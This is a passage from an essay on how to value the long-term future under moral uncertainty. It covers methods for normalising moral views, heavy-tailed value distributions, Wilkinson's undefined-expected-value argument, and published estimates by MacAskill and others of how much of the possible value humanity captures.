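Another method equalises variance, a measure of how widely values are spread. We choose a standard set of probabilities for the possible outcomes, then rescale the views so that their values all have the same variance. No view then has higher stakes than another in general. Moorhouse and MacAskill find that this makes the two options almost equally attractive, with the safety-focused one slightly ahead.

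That result depends on the standard probabilities. If the four outcomes in the table are equally likely, the upside-focused option comes out slightly ahead. If the worst outcome has a probability of 0.1% and the other three are equally likely, the safety-focused option comes out well ahead. When the worst outcome is rare, its value of −10,000 adds less to the variance, so we scale the third view down less and the value it places on avoiding dystopia counts for more.

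The last method matches views pair by pair. The first and third views both count suffering without limit, so we can assume that the worst future is equally bad on both. We multiply the first column by 10,000 to make those two values equal. The second and third views have the same upper limit, so we can assume that good futures have the same value on both, and we leave their columns as they are. This also links the first view to the second, through the third.

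| Method | Safety-focused option | Upside-focused option |
|---|---|---|
| Equal gap from extinction to the best future | 0.53 | −333 |
| Equal variance, all four outcomes equally likely | 0.35 | 0.46 |
| Equal variance, worst outcome rare | 0.63 | −0.17 |
| Pair by pair | 167 | 1,667 |

Extinction is worth 0 in every row, but the other numbers can be compared only within a row. Matching pair by pair makes the upside-focused option ten times as good as the safety-focused one, because a 70% chance of eutopia is worth 7,000 on the rescaled first view.

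I find the pair-by-pair method the most persuasive of the three. It gives common-sense utopia values of 1, 0.8 and 0.8, so the views roughly agree about a hundred billion happy people and disagree mainly about much larger populations. But it assumes that someone who adopts an upper limit comes to care less about happiness, when they could reasonably say that they have come to care more about suffering.

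Moorhouse and MacAskill draw only cautious conclusions. Under the methods they consider most plausible, the best feasible future matters more on the unlimited view than on the limited ones, so the unlimited view should have the most influence on choices between options that are all better than extinction. If so, uncertainty about whether value has a limit doesn't make a mostly-great future much easier to reach.

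### How doubt produces a heavy tail

Being unsure whether value is heavy-tailed is enough to give our expectations a heavy tail. Suppose, for example, that there is a 90% chance that values follow a light-tailed distribution, in which the proportion above x is e^(−x), and a 10% chance that they follow a Pareto distribution with an exponent of 2. The last column combines the two distributions.

| Value above | Light tail | Heavy tail | Combined |
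|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5% | 11% | 5.6% |
| 10 | 0.005% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 30 | about 10⁻¹³ | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 100 | about 10⁻⁴⁴ | 0.01% | 0.001% |

At a value of 3, most of the combined probability comes from the light tail. At 10, about 96% of it comes from the heavy tail, and beyond that the light tail hardly contributes. Our doubt makes very high values ten times less likely than if we were sure of the heavy tail, but their probability still falls at the same rate as the value increases.

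Moorhouse and MacAskill say this makes their argument for a narrow target fairly robust. I think it is less robust than it looks, because the combined distribution describes our uncertainty, not the actual differences between uses of resources. Suppose, as before, that people divide their resources evenly among a million goods. Under the light tail, the best good is typically about 14 times as valuable as the average, so they capture about 7% of the achievable value. Under the heavy tail, they capture 0.2%. The expected share is about 6.5%, close to the light-tailed figure.

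We get a lower number if we average the values before dividing. The expected value of the average good is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 1.1, and that of the best is roughly 0.9 × 14 + 0.1 × 1,000 = 113, so people capture about 1% of the value they could have. The small chance of a heavy tail contributes about 100 of that 113, but only because we measure value in the same units under both distributions. Whether we can do so is the same question as how to compare moral views.

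### If the expected value does not exist

Even if we agree on the units and the probabilities, the future may have no expected value. In *The Unexpected Value of the Future*, the philosopher Wilkinson argues that this could be so even if no possible outcome is infinitely good or bad. He assumes that a life matters equally wherever and whenever someone lives it, and that total value is the sum of the value in each life.

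A coin game shows how an average can fail to exist. We toss a coin until it first lands heads. If that takes n tosses, the outcome is worth 2ⁿ/n when n is odd and −2ⁿ/n when n is even. The first four possible values are therefore 2, −2, 8/3 and −4. The probability of needing n tosses is 1/2ⁿ, so multiplying values by probabilities gives

1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + …

The sum approaches 0.69 if we add the terms in this order, but 0.35 if we take two negative terms after each positive one. Other orders can produce any total. The game, which philosophers call the Pasadena game, has no expected value because it gives us no reason to prefer one order.

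Nobody is likely to play this game with humanity's fate, and Wilkinson accepts that we might even know nobody will. His better argument uses a model of the far future in which life spreads in separate clusters, perhaps in different galaxies. As the universe expands, the clusters move so far apart that a disaster in one can't reach the others. In each period, a cluster may die out or found a new one, and it is at least as likely to found one as to die out. The value of the future depends on how long the clusters last in total, and on whether life in them is good or bad on average.

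In this model, a total that is a hundred times larger is only about ten times less likely, so larger futures add more and more to the average. The exponent in the earlier Pareto calculation would be 0.5, which is too low for a finite average. If life in the clusters were certain to be good, the expected value would be infinite. If it might be either good or bad, the expected value would be undefined, because we would have to subtract one infinite quantity from another.

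Any mixture of models that gives this one even a tiny probability also has no expected value. We then can't use expected value theory to judge whether saving a child's life is better than doing nothing, because neither option has an expected value. Making good futures more likely than bad ones doesn't solve this.

A firm limit on the resources humanity can ever use would cap the total value and so make the expected value exist, but only if we were certain of the limit. Wilkinson thinks we aren't. Measuring value as a share of the best feasible future doesn't help, because that benchmark is only the 99.99th percentile, and the futures beyond it are the ones that keep the expected value from existing.

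We could give extreme outcomes less weight. If we replaced each value in the cluster model with its cube root, keeping losses negative, the average would exist. But we would then be averse to risk when outcomes are good and attracted to it when they are bad. Wilkinson asks whether people who reject both attitudes can still compare their options.

He proposes a method called Invariant Value Theory:

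1. Arrange the possible outcomes from worst to best.
2. Ignore the same small probability ε at each end.
3. Add up the value of what remains, weighted by probability.
4. Reduce ε towards zero and see whether the result approaches a fixed number.

If v(P) is the value of the outcome at percentile P, the value of an option is the limit of ∫ v(P) dP from ε to 1 − ε as ε approaches 0.

If every good outcome has an equally likely and equally bad counterpart, the two ends cancel and the option is worth 0. Saving a life without changing anything else adds the value of that life, as it should. When good outcomes are more likely than bad ones, the result may still grow without limit. To compare two options directly, Wilkinson then takes the difference between them at each percentile and trims the ends in the same way. This lets him compare options that change the risk of extinction, which was not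 possible under some earlier proposals.

Wilkinson argues that trimming both ends equally is not arbitrary, because no other way of trimming gives every symmetric gamble the value at its centre. A more serious problem for us is that the extended method violates independence, one of the four conditions for measuring a future's value by gambles. We could then compare options but not give each future a consistent number between 0 and 1.

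The method also has an extreme practical implication. If the far future is more likely to be good than bad in this model, any increase in the chance of reaching it, however small, is better than any finite benefit to people alive now. If it is more likely to be bad, the same increase is worse than any finite harm to them. Wilkinson suspects that every faithful extension of expected value theory has this implication. People who adopted an upper limit on value to avoid such gambles will probably see this as another reason for the limit.

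### Published estimates

Few people have published numbers for the value of the future, and most of those numbers measure different things. MacAskill's estimates of the captured share are the clearest. Forethought reports that he first put it below 1% and now puts it at 5% to 10%. These estimates are comparable because he is estimating the same quantity each time, and he changed them in response to arguments about convergence and trade.

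| Estimate | What it measures |
|---|---|
| MacAskill: 5% to 10% | Expected share of the possible value, given survival |
| Christiano: perhaps a tenth | Value of a future shaped by a mixture of human wants, compared with one shaped by his own values |
| A forum essayist: about 70% | Probability that future people will have at least slightly wrong values |

Christiano's figure is close to MacAskill's, but the benchmark is different.

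The 70% is a probability of error, not a share of value. The essayist is still optimistic about the future overall, because he expects most mistakes to waste value without creating much that is bad. To convert his figure into an expected share of the possible value captured, we would need to know how much value a mistake loses. If futures with slightly wrong values captured nothing and the rest captured everything, the expected share would be 30%, at least three times MacAskill's estimate. It would fall to 10% if futures with the right values captured only a third of what is possible. The essayist thinks people will probably not try to maximise value, so his own figure for the captured share might be much lower than 30%.

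MacAskill's estimate also depends on how we combine moral views. If the stakes are equal on every view, a one in eight chance that the correct view rates the likely future at 0.8 would alone contribute 10 percentage points to the expected share. Someone who accepts an estimate of 5% to 10% must therefore give little probability or little weight to easygoing views, which rate the likely future highly.

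During the EA Forum's *Existential Choices Debate Week* in March 2025, users voted on how strongly they agreed that extra effort should go to reducing the chance of extinction rather than to improving the futures in which we survive. These priorities depend on what people think they can change as well as on how good they expect the future to be, so we could not infer the captured share voters expected even from an exact average of their votes.

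The voters weren't all answering the same question, either, so two people with the same expectations could have voted on opposite sides. The debate's organisers defined "our" extinction as the end of all intelligent life originating on Earth, so a world in which AI systems killed everyone and built their own civilisation could count as survival. In the *Discussion Thread*, one voter followed this definition and classed most work on AI risk as improving the future, while another ignored it and classed the AI scenario as extinction.

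Estimates of the risk varied just as much. *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (Tremlett, 2025) was a written discussion held the same week. In it, MacAskill put the chance that we pass the point of no return for total extinction this century at perhaps 1% to 5%. Greg Colbourn, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, estimated about a 90% chance that a misaligned superintelligence will wipe out the biosphere unless governments enforce a global moratorium. He doubted that such an AI would count as life or matter morally.

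### Survival compared with quality

In MacAskill's example from the start, with an 80% chance of survival and a captured share of 10%, the most we could gain from quality was 36 times the most we could gain from survival. (Survival there means avoiding any near-total loss of value, not only extinction.) In general, if S is the chance of survival and F is the captured share, the most we could gain is:

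- F × (1 − S) from removing all the risk
- S × (1 − F) from capturing all the value

The next table keeps the chance of survival at 80% and uses captured shares from the sample allocation as well as MacAskill's 10%.

| Captured share | Most to gain from survival | Most to gain from quality | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.785 (nearly equal values) | 0.157 | 0.172 | 1.1 |
| 0.38 (the original example) | 0.076 | 0.496 | 6.5 |
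| 0.10 (MacAskill's example) | 0.02 | 0.72 | 36 |
| 0.01 (heavy tail) | 0.002 | 0.792 | 396 |

Improving the future's quality has a larger potential gain than making survival more likely whenever the captured share is lower than the chance of survival. In the flat case the two gains are almost equal, so the choice would depend on whether quality or survival is easier to improve. Under a heavy tail, quality could be hundreds of times harder to improve than the chance of survival and still be the better cause. This all assumes that the future has positive expected value. If that value were negative, making survival more likely would do harm.

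The gain from one more person or donation differs from the largest possible gain. Suppose the same effort could close 1% of the gap in either survival or quality. With MacAskill's numbers, the improvement in survival would add 0.0002 and the improvement in quality 0.0072. But if the improvement in quality had only a one in 36 chance of lasting, the expected gains would be equal.

Mogensen made a similar objection in the symposium, arguing that extinction is permanent, while changes to values and institutions may fade over time. Improving quality would then be a good bet only if something soon made the changes permanent. MacAskill answered that such lock-in is quite a bit more likely than extinction this century, because advanced AI could enforce institutions indefinitely and settlers might be able to defend a star system against any attacker. Mogensen's instinct was that extinction is at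 least as likely as lock-in. Several voters in the main debate also doubted that anyone could reliably improve the far future, including some who thought that improving it mattered more than preventing extinction.

MacAskill's other reply was that far fewer people work on quality, so the best opportunities are more likely to remain. The US government values preventing one death at around $10 million. By that standard, Americans would pay over $1 trillion for a 0.1 percentage point cut in the risk of a catastrophe that killed all of them. Tremlett doubted that a figure meant for small trade-offs is much use for thinking about extinction. But the contrast with quality holds whatever the exact sum, since hardly anyone is willing to pay for better use of distant galaxies. MacAskill also pointed out that progress on preventing AI takeover had seemed almost impossible a decade earlier, and that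 he had been sceptical of such work himself.

Moral uncertainty is another reason to think that quality is harder to improve. One voter was uneasy about shaping the future beyond making sure that it exists, because he would probably reject many visions of it that seemed fine a century ago. Suppose a project raises the captured share by 0.10 on one view and lowers it by 0.08 on another. If the views are equally likely and have equal stakes, the expected gain is only 0.01, and people who hold the second view have good reason to oppose the project. Preventing digital workers from suffering should meet much less such opposition, since almost every moral view counts it as an improvement.
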